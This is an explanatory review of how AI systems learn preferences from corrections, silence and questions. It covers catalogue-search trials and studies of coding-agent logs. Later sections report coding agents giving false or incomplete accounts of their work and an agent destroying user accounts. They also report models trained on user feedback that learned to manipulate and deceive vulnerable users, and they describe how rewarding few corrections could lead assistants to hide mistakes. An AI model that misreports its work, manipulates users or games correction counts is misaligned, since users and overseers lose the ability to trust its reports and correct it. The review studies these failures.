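How much a choice reveals about someone's preferences can depend as much on the situation as on the kind of feedback. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) describe an official deciding whether to quarantine travellers during an outbreak. Nobody would quarantine a traveller whose perfectly accurate test was negative, so that decision reveals nothing about the official. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, the decision depends on how the official weighs public health against personal freedom.

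Let c be the harm of quarantining a healthy traveller and 1 − c the harm of releasing an infected one. If the probability of infection is q, the expected harm is (1 − q)c from quarantine and q(1 − c) from release. These are equal when q = c, so the official should quarantine everyone whose probability of infection is at least c. If she releases someone with a 20% chance of infection and quarantines someone with a 30% chance, c must be between 0.2 and 0.3.

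Laidlaw and Russell show that an observer can estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence after seeing 74 decisions, if the probabilities of infection are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If cases near the threshold are only a tenth as common, the same guarantee requires 738 decisions, and if every case is clear-cut, no number is enough.

They can also allow for people who consistently overlook something, which the noisy-choice rule does not. For example, a doctor may decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack by looking only at blood pressure and heart rate. Under certain conditions, an observer can still learn how she weighs missing a heart attack against treating a patient who isn't having one, even without knowing in advance which information she ignores, but the observer needs to see more of her decisions.

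This is compatible with the finding of Bıyık and colleagues that systems should ask questions people find easy, because the official is unsure about the facts but knows what she wants. She applies the same threshold every time, so her decisions near it are very informative. If she had no firm view about how to weigh freedom against health, those decisions would be partly random and much less informative.

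The same reasoning applies to corrections. If an assistant books a traveller's flight on the wrong day, almost anyone in her place would correct it, so the correction reveals little about her in particular. If she pays $40 more to avoid a connecting airport, the assistant learns something it could not have guessed. An assistant should therefore learn more about a person's tastes from her changes to a decent draft than from her repairs to a bad one.

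### What does silence mean?

Most of the time, people don't correct anything. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) describes the usual assumption that a person who does not intervene endorses what the robot is doing. In the framework of Jeon and colleagues, silence is a choice because the person could have objected, but this holds only if she was paying attention.

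Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that the traveller minds a certain airport, and it proposes a trip through it. If she looks at the trip and minds, she objects 80% of the time. If she doesn't mind, she says nothing. The value of her silence depends on how likely she was to look:

| Chance that she looked | Chance that she minds, given her silence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 17% |
| 50% | 38% |
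| 10% | 48% |
| 0% | 50% |

Repeated silence can be especially misleading. Suppose she says nothing about ten such trips. If she had a separate 10% chance of checking each one, the probability that she minds would fall to 30%. But people have habits. If one traveller in ten checks every trip and the rest never check, ten silences leave the probability at 47%, because she is probably one of those who never check. An assistant that treats each silence as independent evidence will become too confident that she doesn't mind.

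Even when she has looked, she may let a small fault pass to save effort. Her silence is therefore better evidence of approval when objecting takes one click than when she has to write a message.

How readily people object also depends on what they think of the system. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) describes an earlier study by the same researchers, in which people intervened sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when a robot seemed more competent. So if people correct a robot more often after it appears to improve, their preferences may not have changed.

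A system can infer more from a person's silence if it learns when that person tends to intervene. *MILE* (2025) does this for robots. In a study with ten people, who intervened about 30–40% of the time, its model predicted their interventions better than a rule that always predicted silence. But these people had been asked to supervise the robot. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) found that some users of AI web agents take a "hands-off" approach, and their silence while the agent works is much weaker evidence.

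What a person does next may show whether she looked. If she changes the departure time and leaves the airport alone, she has probably seen the airport. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), a language model judges whether a user's latest message is positive or negative feedback, and its instructions list moving on to the next stage as a positive sign. This is better evidence than no reply, but the user may have moved on because she had given up on getting a better answer.

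Silence also affects the meaning of the feedback people give. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz and colleagues point out that someone who rarely uses the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons probably has a strong opinion when she does. A system should therefore give her rating more weight than one it asked for. It should also not assume that the answers people choose to rate are typical of the rest.

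A robot can also learn from which kind of feedback a person chooses to give. Jeon and colleagues simulated someone who could either correct a robot's path or switch the robot off. In one layout, every available correction would have taken the robot through lava, so she switched it off. A robot that took the unused corrections into account became more confident that lava was bad than one that considered only the switch. This helped as long as she chose sensibly between the two kinds of feedback. When she chose at random, the robot still treated her choice as evidence of what she wanted, and it learned worse than if it had ignored the unused option.

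## Which has worked better when people tried them side by side?

Tests with simulated people can show how much a system could learn from each kind of feedback, but not whether real people get what they want. Most trials that test this have people search a catalogue, because researchers can then check whether each person found the item they like best.

### Filling in a form or criticising examples

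*Evaluating Preference-Based Search Tools* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2006) compared an ordinary search form with two versions of an example-critiquing tool. The form asked people for their preferences and listed the closest matches. Critiquing was almost three times as accurate as the form and took only slightly more effort.

*Decision accuracy* in this research means the share of people who find the option they like best. A later paper by Viappiani and colleagues describes the usual test. Each person picks an item using the tool, then looks through all the available options and chooses again. If she switches, the tool failed to lead her to her favourite.

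Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the form could have led at most a little over a third of people to their favourite. One likely reason for this low accuracy is that forms prompt people to state a means instead of an end, as when the traveller gave a departure time. Viappiani and colleagues give the example of a student whose only requirement is that a place be unfurnished. When a tool asks what type of housing she wants, she answers "apartment" because apartments are the most likely to be unfurnished. The tool then ranks an apartment above the unfurnished studio that would have suited her best.

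However, a fixed form is a weak way of asking people what they want. A good interviewer would ask the student why she wanted an apartment, and might discover that she only cared about the furniture. The trial is therefore a reason to prefer critiquing to forms, but not necessarily to a conversation. Combining questions with examples may be best. Viappiani and colleagues describe ExpertClerk, a program modelled on a human sales clerk, which asks questions to narrow the catalogue and then proposes three contrasting products. Its developer found this more efficient than only asking or only proposing.

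### The FlatFinder studies

FlatFinder was a website where students could search about 200 real housing offers. They entered preferences such as "less than 600 francs", rated the importance of each from 1 to 5, and could add, change or delete preferences after seeing some offers. Viappiani and colleagues built two versions. One showed the six offers that best matched the student's stated preferences. The other showed the three best matches and three suggestions chosen to prompt new preferences.

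During the winter of 2004–2005, the site alternated between the two versions for different visitors. These are the averages for 63 users:

| | Six best matches | Three best matches and three suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences stated at the start | 2.39 | 2.23 |
| Preferences added | 0.64 | 1.46 |
| Preferences at the end | 3.04 | 3.69 |
| Rounds of critiquing | 2.89 | 3.00 |

People who saw suggestions added more than twice as many preferences in about the same number of rounds. In *Increasing User Decision Accuracy using Suggestions*, Pu, Viappiani and Faltings relate this to the *prominence effect*, people's tendency to choose mainly by one or a few features. If every option on the screen does well on those features, people have little reason to think about other features.

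More than a hundred people tried the site, and the 63 were active users who had revised their preferences over several rounds. If suggestions affected who kept going, the two groups may have differed in other ways too. The researchers also could not tell whether these users found better housing.

Forty students who were interested in finding a better apartment took part in a test of accuracy. Each student searched with one version and chose a favourite, then searched with the other version and named a new favourite if she found something better. Finally, she went through all 100 apartments used in the test and said which was best. Half the students started with each version.

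| Group | Version used first | Found their favourite | Version used second | Found their favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Without suggestions | 45% | With suggestions | 80% |
| 2 | With suggestions | 72% | Without suggestions | 67% |

The paper's claim that suggestions improve accuracy by "up to 78%" comes from group 1, whose accuracy rose from 45% to 80%, a relative increase of 78%. Practice could explain some of this improvement, because these students were searching for the second time. Group 2 also searched twice, and its accuracy fell from 72% to 67%, a difference of about one person. This suggests that practice alone does little, but group 2 had less room to improve and had already learned from the suggestions.

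The fairest comparison is between the two groups' first searches, because nobody had practised yet. Accuracy was 45% without suggestions and 72% with them. This is still a large difference, but with about 20 people in each group, it could be due to chance. The first search took an average of 7 minutes 39 seconds with suggestions and 8 minutes 9 seconds without.

Both versions of FlatFinder let people critique the apartments they saw, and both showed six at a time. They differed only in which apartments they showed, so the study does not test critiquing itself. It does suggest that how well critiquing works depends on the examples. More than half of the students in group 1 missed their favourite when they saw only the best matches.

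### Did suggestions help people find a preference or give them one?

Viappiani and colleagues argue that suggestions work by prompting people to state more preferences. Among students who missed their favourite in the first search, 5 of the 6 who then stated more preferences (83%) found it in the second, compared with 5 of the 11 others (45%). Most of these 17 students were in group 1, so the suggestions they saw in the second search could have improved their choices in other ways. A statistical test did not confirm that the additional preferences explained the improvement. The researchers think that suggestions may also have led people to state better preferences.

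Students also chose apartments that cost about 7% more when they used the version with suggestions. Viappiani and colleagues take this as a sign of satisfaction, since people would pay more only for something that suited them better in other ways. But seeing attractive apartments may also have made the students want things they had not cared about before.

The accuracy test cannot distinguish between these explanations. Students read the full list only after using both versions, so the suggestions could have influenced their final judgement of which apartment was best. That influence may not matter to a student who is happy with her new home, but it matters more if the suggestions are chosen by a company that earns more from expensive apartments.

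### Looking for something better than the first choice

Other trials tested whether critiquing helps people weigh one feature against another. In *Evaluating product search and recommender systems for E-commerce environments*, Pu, Chen and Kumar (2008) asked 22 students and staff at a Swiss university to use both a critiquing tool and a *ranked list*, which they could sort by features such as price or size. Each tool had its own set of 50 apartments.

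Participants first chose a favourite. They then had to find alternatives to it, such as an apartment that was 5 square metres bigger and worse in at most two other respects. Averaging the results for the two orders in which people used the tools gives these figures:

| Task | Time per question, ranked list | Time per question, critiquing | Wrong answers, ranked list | Wrong answers, critiquing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
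| Choose a favourite | 86 seconds | 76 seconds | – | – |
| Improve one feature, give up one | 70 seconds | 60 seconds | 60% | 20% |
| Improve one feature, give up up to two | 66 seconds | 48 seconds | 40% | 20% |

The difference in time was statistically significant only for the hardest tasks. The difference in errors was significant for tasks that allowed one compromise, but not quite for those that allowed two.

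The critiquing tool had an advantage in this test because its controls matched the questions. To find a bigger apartment, people could tick "bigger area" and mark the features they would compromise on, but with the ranked list they had to check the alternatives by eye. The researchers also decided what counted as a correct answer, so the test measured how well people could find an apartment that met given conditions, not whether they found the one they liked best.

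Participants made more mistakes with the ranked list, but 10 of the 22 preferred it, and more people felt confident in their answers when using it. Many complained that the critiquing tool, which showed seven apartments at a time, "hides something from me". They had some reason to worry, because seven may be too few. *User-Involved Preference Elicitation for Product Search and Recommender Systems* (Pu and Chen, 2008) reports that a tool with a slightly inaccurate model of up to five preferences typically has to show between 5 and 20 items to be sure of including the person's favourite.

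Showing people seven apartments was usually enough. When Pu and colleagues let people scroll through all 50 in a small trial, only one person chose an apartment outside the first seven. The researchers then designed a version that showed all 50 at once, with the seven recommended ones in larger type, and people felt more confident about their choices. An assistant that proposes a single flight may likewise earn more trust if it also shows the flights it rejected, even if the traveller would not choose any of them.

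In another trial, 28 people chose an item and then used a critiquing tool to look for alternatives that were better in some ways and worse in others. Pu and Chen report that accuracy rose by up to 57%. Some of this improvement may have come from spending more time looking. Still, the result suggests that people often settle on an item before finding the one they like best, and that an assistant should not treat a user's first acceptance as proof that it has found her favourite.

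Pu and Chen also report that every participant in their earlier user studies changed at least one initial preference while searching. Often no product met all of their initial requirements, so they had to compromise. The changes therefore don't show that everyone discovered something new about what they wanted. For example, someone who raises her budget from 600 to 700 francs may still prefer to pay 600.

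### Who should think of the objection?

A system can also suggest objections for people to choose from. *Dynamic critiquing* tools recommend one product at a time and offer ready-made responses such as "different manufacturer, slower processor and cheaper". This falls somewhere between asking and being corrected, because the system suggests the objection and the person decides whether it applies.

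In one trial that Pu and Chen describe, people who often used such ready-made critiques finished their search in 6 rounds, compared with 29 for others. But participants chose how often to use them, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much they already knew. A short search can also end in a poor choice.

Chen and Pu, in *Evaluating Critiquing-Based Recommender Agents*, made a better comparison by having 36 people use both kinds of tool. People chose more accurately, with less mental effort and more confidence, when they made up their own critiques (example critiquing) than when they picked from critiques the tool suggested. Example critiquing also normally shows several products at a time, which could have helped. Chen (2008), in *User Decision Improvement and Trust Building in Product Recommender Systems*, attributes the advantage both to showing several products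 and to letting people combine critiques as they like.

Ready-made critiques are more useful when they reflect what the person has already said. In *Experiments on the Preference-Based Organization Interface in Recommender Systems*, Chen and Pu had 44 people try tools that suggested critiques in different ways. One based its suggestions on the user's stated preferences, and people picked these suggestions more often than they wrote their own critiques. They also spent less time and effort than with a tool that based its suggestions only on patterns in the catalogue.

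This makes sense because a suggested critique saves effort only if it is close to what the person wanted to say. A traveller who has asked for a short journey may welcome a button for "faster, but more expensive", but a button for "cheaper, but with a longer wait" only gives them more to read. People also need to be able to write their own objections, because the suggestions can leave out the one that matters to them.

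### Trials with robots and language models

Robots can learn from demonstrations, corrections and questions in turn, but the trials with people described so far mostly compare different ways of using one kind of feedback, such as pushes or questions. Merker and colleagues combined two kinds by having their robot ask questions to fill gaps left by demonstrations, but they did not test whether people would have taught it more by correcting it.

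The largest human trials of AI interviewers have a similar limitation. The GATE experiment and the study of social media feeds both compared questions with written descriptions. Neither had a group that spent the same amount of time correcting the system's attempts.

These results cannot be combined with those of the catalogue trials to rank the methods. Everyone who fills in a form gets the same questions, while a language model can respond to what a person has just said, so critiquing could work better than forms but worse than a good AI interviewer.

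A direct trial could give everyone the same assistant and five minutes to plan a trip. One group would answer questions before seeing any itinerary, another would get an itinerary immediately and correct it, and a third would do some of each. Afterwards, everyone would look through a wide range of other trips and say whether any was better than their own. The assistant would then plan each person a second trip without further help, to show how much it had learned about them.

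Ideally, half the participants would plan a trip somewhere they knew well and half somewhere unfamiliar. If people mostly forget to mention preferences they already have, questions should work well, especially for familiar places. If they mostly form preferences when they see the options, corrections should have a bigger advantage for unfamiliar places. The trial would also need to record how long people waited for each attempt, because five minutes allows many short questions but perhaps only a few full itineraries.

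Such a trial would need to be much larger than most of the catalogue trials. Researchers would need about 50 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between FlatFinder's first searches (45% and 72%). They would need almost 400 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60%.

### How far do the catalogue results apply?

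Small samples make the exact percentages unreliable. In FlatFinder's first group, 9 of 20 people found their favourite, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 68%. The critiquing trials also come largely from one group of researchers in Switzerland, who were testing tools they had built. Similar results from other researchers using different tools would make the evidence more convincing.

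The participants were students looking for a home near their university, so they had a real interest in the result. This makes FlatFinder more realistic than a study of imaginary purchases. But the students may have had similar budgets and cared about similar features, which would make it easier to design a tool for them than for the general public.

People also seem to put more effort into a search when researchers are watching. In the supervised FlatFinder study, students stated an average of 4.8 preferences without suggestions and 5.8 with them. Users of the public website finished with 3.0 and 3.7. A method that works when people criticise several rounds of examples may do less well with someone who wants a quick answer.

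Catalogues also make corrections unusually easy. Every apartment has a price, a size and a distance from the university, so a tool can match an objection to the exact feature and find another apartment without that fault. A complaint that an essay "sounds wrong" is much harder to act on, and fixing one paragraph may spoil another. Researchers also can't check every possible essay for a better one, so they would need another measure of success, such as whether the person is still satisfied a week later.

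The evidence is therefore strongest for choosing among existing products with known features. For that task, a tool should show people a few varied options early and let them object in their own words, rather than make them fill in a long form first. For writing and programming, these trials are a good reason to compare showing early drafts with asking questions, but we cannot tell from them which would work better.

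## What do people correct in everyday use?

Many programmers publish their conversations with coding agents alongside their code. These logs show what people object to when no researcher has set the task. Many of the objections repeat an instruction the agent had already received, which suggests that corrections may not mainly reveal unstated preferences.

### How often programmers object

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source programmers who chose to publish their logs through a tool called Entire. The sessions contained more than 229,000 prompts, and a language model judged whether each one objected to what the agent had just done.

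In sessions with Claude Code, the most common agent, users objected in about 46% of prompts and interrupted the agent in about another 4.5%. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns. Users objected most often (74% of prompts) during work on visual interfaces, where faults are easy to see, and in a group of prompts about version control that came mostly from Entire's own project.

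The total rose from 44% in the April 2026 release of *SWE-chat* to 50% in the newer release, which has more than three times as many sessions and covers many more projects. The rise probably does not mean that agents got worse, because the rate stayed fairly steady within the newer data, and the share of agents' code that users kept rose from 44% to 59% between releases. The figures are approximate, since the labelling model's judgements of whether a prompt was an objection matched the researchers' in only 79 of 100 test cases.

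Baumann and colleagues also sorted sessions by how the user behaved. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal but corrects details meticulously. Users changed their goal midway in 4.6% of sessions where the agent wrote almost all the code, and in 8.0% of the others.

Programmers with a steady goal can still discover new preferences, so this evidence does not show that they know what they want from the start. A programmer may want a login page all along and realise that she dislikes pop-up windows only when the agent produces one. The labels for individual prompts do not show whether a preference is new either, because the "correction" label covers both "I said X not Y", which repeats an instruction, and "actually the API uses POST not GET", which adds a fact.

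### Does a complaint add anything new?

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause of each complaint in 20,574 sessions, 5,785 from the earlier release of SWE-chat and the rest from a similar tool called SpecStory. GPT-5.4 read each session and recorded every episode in which the developer visibly objected to something the agent had done, with quotations as evidence. In a second pass, it rejected almost half of these records, often because the log did not show whether the agent was at fault. That left 16,118 episodes of what the researchers call misalignment. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 200 episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

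In 38% of the episodes, the agent broke an explicit constraint, and in 27% it misread what the developer wanted. Tang and colleagues traced 44% of the misreadings to an underspecified request. For example, a developer asked whether the agent could "paginate" a web page. The agent made more items load as the user scrolled, and the developer then asked how to get to the next page. Misreadings caused by underspecified requests fit the idea that corrections reveal unstated preferences, but they make up only about 12% of all episodes.

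The study's figures for causes allow a rough estimate of how many complaints contain new information. The last column is an interpretation of the causes, not a measurement from the study.

| Cause | Share of episodes | What the complaint probably adds |
|---|---|---|
| The request was ambiguous or incomplete | 15.4% | A preference the developer had not made clear |
| The agent ignored, forgot or overrode an instruction | 43.2% | Little, because the developer had already said it |
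| The agent did more than the developer asked | 9.5% | Sometimes a new preference |
| The agent acted before checking the project | 11.1% | Usually a fact about the project |
| Unclear | 26.9% | Unknown |

The shares add up to 106% because some episodes have two causes. Complaints that repeat an instruction outnumber those that clarify an incomplete request by 2.8 to 1.

Some of the remaining complaints also reveal preferences. One developer asked why a slide was in landscape format, and the agent changed its shape without being asked. The developer replied that the whole presentation should be in landscape. Tang and colleagues blame the agent for overstepping, but the reply also gave the agent new information. Complaints with an unclear cause are probably less revealing. Many concern faulty code or false claims of success, and a developer who pastes in an error message is only telling the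 agent that the program doesn't work. If every complaint outside the second row revealed a new preference, the total share would be about 57%, but the true figure is probably much closer to 15%.

The cause labels are the least reliable part of this estimate. They matched the researchers' agreed answers only 72% of the time, and the two researchers initially agreed with each other in only 65% of cases. If about a third of the complaints in the second row belonged in the first, the two rows would be equal.

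One of the study's examples shows how this could happen. An agent setting up passwordless login made changes that destroyed a store of user accounts. The developer objected, and the agent then proposed changes that would have deleted the accounts again. The study labels this as a failure to follow an instruction, but describes the constraint as one the agent should have inferred once the data was lost. So the developer may not have stated the constraint beforehand, in which case only the second objection was a repetition.

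The ratio of repeated instructions to clarifications also depends on the tool. It is about 2 to 1 in code editors with a built-in assistant and about 5 to 1 with command-line agents. People tend to give command-line agents broader tasks, which may involve more rules to break. Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes of misalignment became rarer per user message, but broken constraints made up a growing share of them with both kinds of tool.

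### Requests for changes that are not complaints

A developer who sees a grey button and asks for a blue one is correcting the agent's work, but not necessarily complaining about it. Baumann and colleagues told their labelling model to treat "change the button color to blue" as a normal next step. Tang and colleagues counted only breakdowns, and left out preferences beyond the developer's instructions and intentions because chat logs are not reliable evidence of them. Both studies therefore miss many of the corrections most likely to reveal a new preference.

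*Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how common these requests are. The study classified 74,998 messages from 11,579 sessions in code editors. About 25% asked for changes to existing code and only 6% for something entirely new. Another 24% reported failures, and 7% redirected an agent that had missed the developer's intent. Subtracting the overlap between change requests and redirections leaves about 22% of messages that asked for a change without saying that the agent had misunderstood, three times as many as the redirections.

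Some of these requests don't reveal preferences. For example, one developer had added a field to one part of a program and wanted the agent to update another part to match. Other developers may have been following a plan they had from the start. Still, developers probably formed some of their preferences while looking at the agent's work.

Kim, Wu and Kim (2026, *SWE-WhatIf*) used language models to work out what each user wanted over a whole session and what had prompted each request. In 23 of 58 sessions, at least one of the user's wishes arose only because of something that happened during the work, such as a test result that suggested another change. They chose sessions in which the user objected to something, so the share may differ in other sessions.

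A system that learns only from complaints would therefore miss many new preferences. It would also misunderstand many of the complaints, because a developer who repeats an instruction needs the agent to obey what it has already been told. This is a good reason to turn corrections into lasting rules with automatic checks, as Zhou and colleagues do with TellOnce.

### What the logs leave out

Developers often fix a coding agent's work without telling the agent. They do so when a change is simple, when making it themselves is quicker than writing another prompt, or when they expect more prompting to be a waste of time (*The Work Behind Delegation*, a 2026 framework for supervising coding agents).

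Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code* that users made changes in 59.0% of SWE-chat sessions, although many of these changes were probably separate work and not fixes.

In the sessions where Baumann and colleagues could trace who wrote each line, developers also deleted about 30% of the agents' code before saving the final version. The researchers checked 100 of these deletions by hand, and in 92 cases the code had not reappeared in any form. The deletions show that developers did not want the code, but they do not show why.

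These silent corrections probably make new preferences look rarer than they are. A developer who dislikes a variable's name can change it in seconds without telling the agent, but is likely to speak up if the agent keeps ignoring instructions. Tang and colleagues likewise expect logs to capture broken constraints more completely than small coding errors that people fix themselves.

Logs can also leave out the worst sessions. If a user abandons everything the agent has written, Entire does not publish the session. A language model rated the success of the sessions in SWE-chat at 73 out of 100 on average. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% of all sessions were missing for this reason and deserved a zero, the average would be 59.

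### When agents misreport their own work

People can't correct a fault they don't know about, and agents sometimes hide faults by describing their work inaccurately. This happened in 23% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues found. In one, a developer asked an agent to check that a feature was finished. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place, but when the developer tried the feature, it gave an error because the database lacked a column it needed.

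More than a quarter of these false reports also involved a broken constraint, such as when an agent claimed to have met a condition it had not. A developer who believes such a claim has no reason to repeat the instruction. The study counts only false reports that developers noticed, so it cannot show how many they believed.

Estimates of how common the problem is vary widely. The study's figure works out to about 18 false reports per 100 sessions, but Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research organisation Transluce that found agents overselling their success in only 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. The two analyses probably used different criteria. An agent that wrongly believes its code works has given a false report, but it may not have exaggerated what it knew.

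A report can also mislead by leaving something out. In an experiment in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), simulated supervisors read agents' reports and gave further instructions. They changed their instructions 18.9 percentage points more often when told a fact the report had omitted than when reminded of something they already knew. However, few of the new instructions explicitly addressed the omitted fact, and the experiment did not show that the changes led to better software.

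### Conversations outside programming

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT chats that users let researchers publish in return for free access. Claude Opus 4.6 judged that 63% of the conversations had gone wrong in some way. In 79% of those, the user gave no clear sign of a problem. The failure was visible in another 12% and partly visible in the rest.

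In most of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no chance to complain in the chat. Among longer conversations, the share of failures with no clear sign fell to 50%. The most common pattern was "the walkaway", in which the user leaves abruptly, but people also leave when they have what they need. Two AI models gave the same label 94% of the time for whether and how visibly a conversation had failed, but the users never said whether they were satisfied.

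The conversations date from 2023 and 2024, so Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the same requests. The newer models failed much less often, and most of their failures were still invisible. This test provides little evidence about whether people now complain more, because no users saw the new answers.

Another of their categories, which *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) also uses, covers users who repeatedly correct a model but get much the same answer each time. This pattern was uncommon in WildChat, perhaps because people gave up first. Potts and Sudhof did not measure how many objections contained new information, so the estimate for programmers may not apply to people who want help writing an essay or planning a holiday.

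### Scoring agents by how much correction they need

Two agents may produce equally good code even if one needed far more correction. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference by replaying real sessions with new agents, using tasks built from 109 of 11,260 recorded sessions. Each agent starts with the original code and the user's first request. A language model plays the user and decides after each agent turn whether to send a message, based on what the real user wanted and when they stepped in.

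Another model then labels the simulated user's messages to calculate a score:

User Correction = number of corrections + 0.2 × number of nudges.

In a correction, the user says that something is wrong, while in a nudge the user only hints at it. Two corrections and one nudge give a score of 2.2, and lower scores are better. The score excludes new requirements that the user reveals along the way, so it measures only how often an agent falls short of what the user wants.

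Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest average score of the seven models tested, at 1.38, and completed 63% of the tasks. MiniMax-2.7 had the highest, at 2.17, and completed 40%. Across all seven, the correlation between the score and the completion rate was −0.92, partly because an agent that makes more mistakes gives the user more to correct. But GLM-5.2 completed fewer tasks than GPT-5.5 and still needed slightly less correction.

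An agent could also get a low score because the simulated user fails to object. When Kim and colleagues tested this simulator, in 96% of replays it let the agent carry on at least once where the real user had stepped in. A simulated user can miss things that a real one would have corrected even if it sounds natural. Wu and colleagues had found that people could not reliably tell simulated users from real ones.

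Kim and colleagues built a simulator that keeps track of what the user wants, what would satisfy them and when each wish arises. They multiply the share of goals an agent meets by

(real user's follow-up messages + 1) / (simulated user's follow-up messages + 1).

If an agent meets 80% of the goals but needs seven follow-up messages where the real user sent five, its score is 80% × 6/8 = 60%. The simulator was tested by comparing an agent told to avoid whatever the real user had objected to with one told to repeat it. The first agent won 66.3% of the comparisons that used the new simulator and 55.6% of those that used the SWE-Together simulator, which was not clearly better than chance.

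Which of the five models did best depended on how much the user said at the start. GPT-6 Sol came first and Claude Opus 5.5 third when the opening request was detailed, and they swapped places when it was brief. GPT-6 Sol also came first when none of the user's wishes depended on what happened during the work, but fourth when some did. Each model attempted each task only once, and each group contained 23 to 35 tasks, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

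## When does correction fail, and when should a system ask first?

Programmers can often let coding agents make mistakes and correct them afterwards, because most mistakes in code are easy to reverse. A developer who dislikes a change can go back to the last saved version. Correcting an assistant that has bought a traveller the wrong non-refundable ticket does not get her money back. Corrections also do little good if she never notices the mistake, or if the assistant's suggestions have changed what she wants. Asking her beforehand solves some of these problems, as long as she can answer.

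### Harm that a correction cannot undo

A correction can come after a system has already done permanent damage. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses an extreme example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI system carries out a plan to stop climate change that also turns the sky orange permanently. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regularly updating a system's objective keeps improving the results, but their proof assumes that damaged features of the world can recover.

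The assistant can avoid uncorrectable mistakes by proposing permanent steps before taking them, but it has to know which steps are permanent. It will probably realise that a purchase is permanent, but it may not know that airlines usually cancel the remaining flights on a ticket if the traveller skips the first one.

Dutta and colleagues recommend that people and AI systems build complex things together, step by step. Someone who sees only the finished product has had no chance to catch an early decision based on a wrong assumption. But every extra step takes more of their time.

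### Faults that the person cannot see

The traveller can correct the choice of airport because she can see it in the itinerary, but she cannot see that the assistant has misread the visa rules. The assistant's own account of its work may not help, since coding agents often misreport what they have done. Asking her beforehand would not help either, because she obviously wants a trip she is allowed to take. Errors of this kind need an independent check.

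In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) suggest building such checks into training. A coding assistant would practise with a simulated user who can see only some of the tests that the program must pass. Its reward would depend on all of them, so it would have a reason to look for bugs that the user misses. They have not tried this yet, and it would work only for faults that somebody thought to test for, which excludes preferences that nobody has written down.

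### The work of checking

To correct a system's work, people first have to read it. Dutta and colleagues cite studies in which programmers became less productive when AI pushed them into the passive role of reviewing code. This is partly because they spend their time judging work instead of producing it, and because the AI interrupts them. The AI may also make easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder.

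Corrections and questions both take effort from the person, so a system should remember her corrections and ask her only when her answer is likely to matter.

### Drafts that change what people want

Someone who reads a draft before making up her mind may end up adopting its position. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), researchers asked people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on a language model than among people who had no access to one. The researchers conclude that the essays failed to convey what the writers thought. The writers may have kept their opinions and simply accepted a bland essay, so the result shows what they were willing to submit, but not whether their minds changed or what they later wanted.

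People also often misjudge what has influenced them. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants saw AI summaries and user reviews of products, then said which had mattered more to them. Their answers matched the measured effect on their intention to buy in 67.4% of cases. In 27.8%, they credited the reviews although the AI summary had influenced them more, and in 4.8% they made the opposite mistake. Asking a user whether an assistant's draft swayed her therefore cannot rule out that it did.

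Asking questions may not avoid the problem either. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that advice from an AI made people's choices more alike, even though the AI tended to tell each person what they wanted to hear. The researchers found no evidence that the effect depended on how many questions the AI asked. The increased similarity may not be bad, since good information can lead different people to the same sensible decision. The casino experiment also showed that the form of a question can reverse a person's apparent preference, even when there is no draft.

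The person can write a line or two about her view before she opens the draft, so that she has something to compare it with. The assistant can also offer drafts that differ in substance. These precautions hardly seem worth the effort for a routine email, but they may be worth it for an essay meant to express her opinion.

### What if developers reward a system for needing few corrections?

Developers who train an assistant to need few corrections, which seems like a sign of quality, may reward it for making its mistakes harder to notice. Suppose assistant A makes 10 mistakes in a month and its user notices and corrects 9 of them. Assistant B makes 20, but it describes its work so reassuringly that she notices and corrects only 5. B would earn more reward because it needs fewer corrections, although it leaves 15 mistakes in place and A leaves only one.

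In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive those users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer who read a small random sample of the conversations could easily have missed the manipulation.

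The models in this experiment learned from users' approval, such as a thumbs-up, not from a count of corrections. But both kinds of feedback depend on what the user notices, so a count of corrections probably has the same weakness. The experiment does not show how often real products behave this way.

A system can also reduce corrections by influencing the user or changing the task. Laidlaw and colleagues briefly tried rewarding a building assistant only for its own actions, and warn that such an assistant could earn more reward by preventing the person from acting. Dutta and colleagues mention a 2025 finding by the AI company Anthropic that language models sometimes respond to failure by redefining the goal as an easier one.

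Dutta and colleagues suggest training agents to follow explicit rules, such as always telling the person clearly when the objective changes. Developers could also have experts examine a random sample of the work that users accepted. Unlike a count of corrections, this would show how many mistakes users miss.

### A rule for asking or acting

These objections suggest what an assistant should weigh up before it decides whether to ask. The following rule is only an illustration, not a finding from any study. Suppose the assistant has a plan that may contain an error, and let

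- p be the chance of an error,
- u the chance that an error goes unnoticed,
- k the effort of correcting it,
- h the lasting harm that remains after the correction,
- d the cost of an error that goes unnoticed.

The expected cost of acting is then

C = p[(1 − u)(k + h) + ud].

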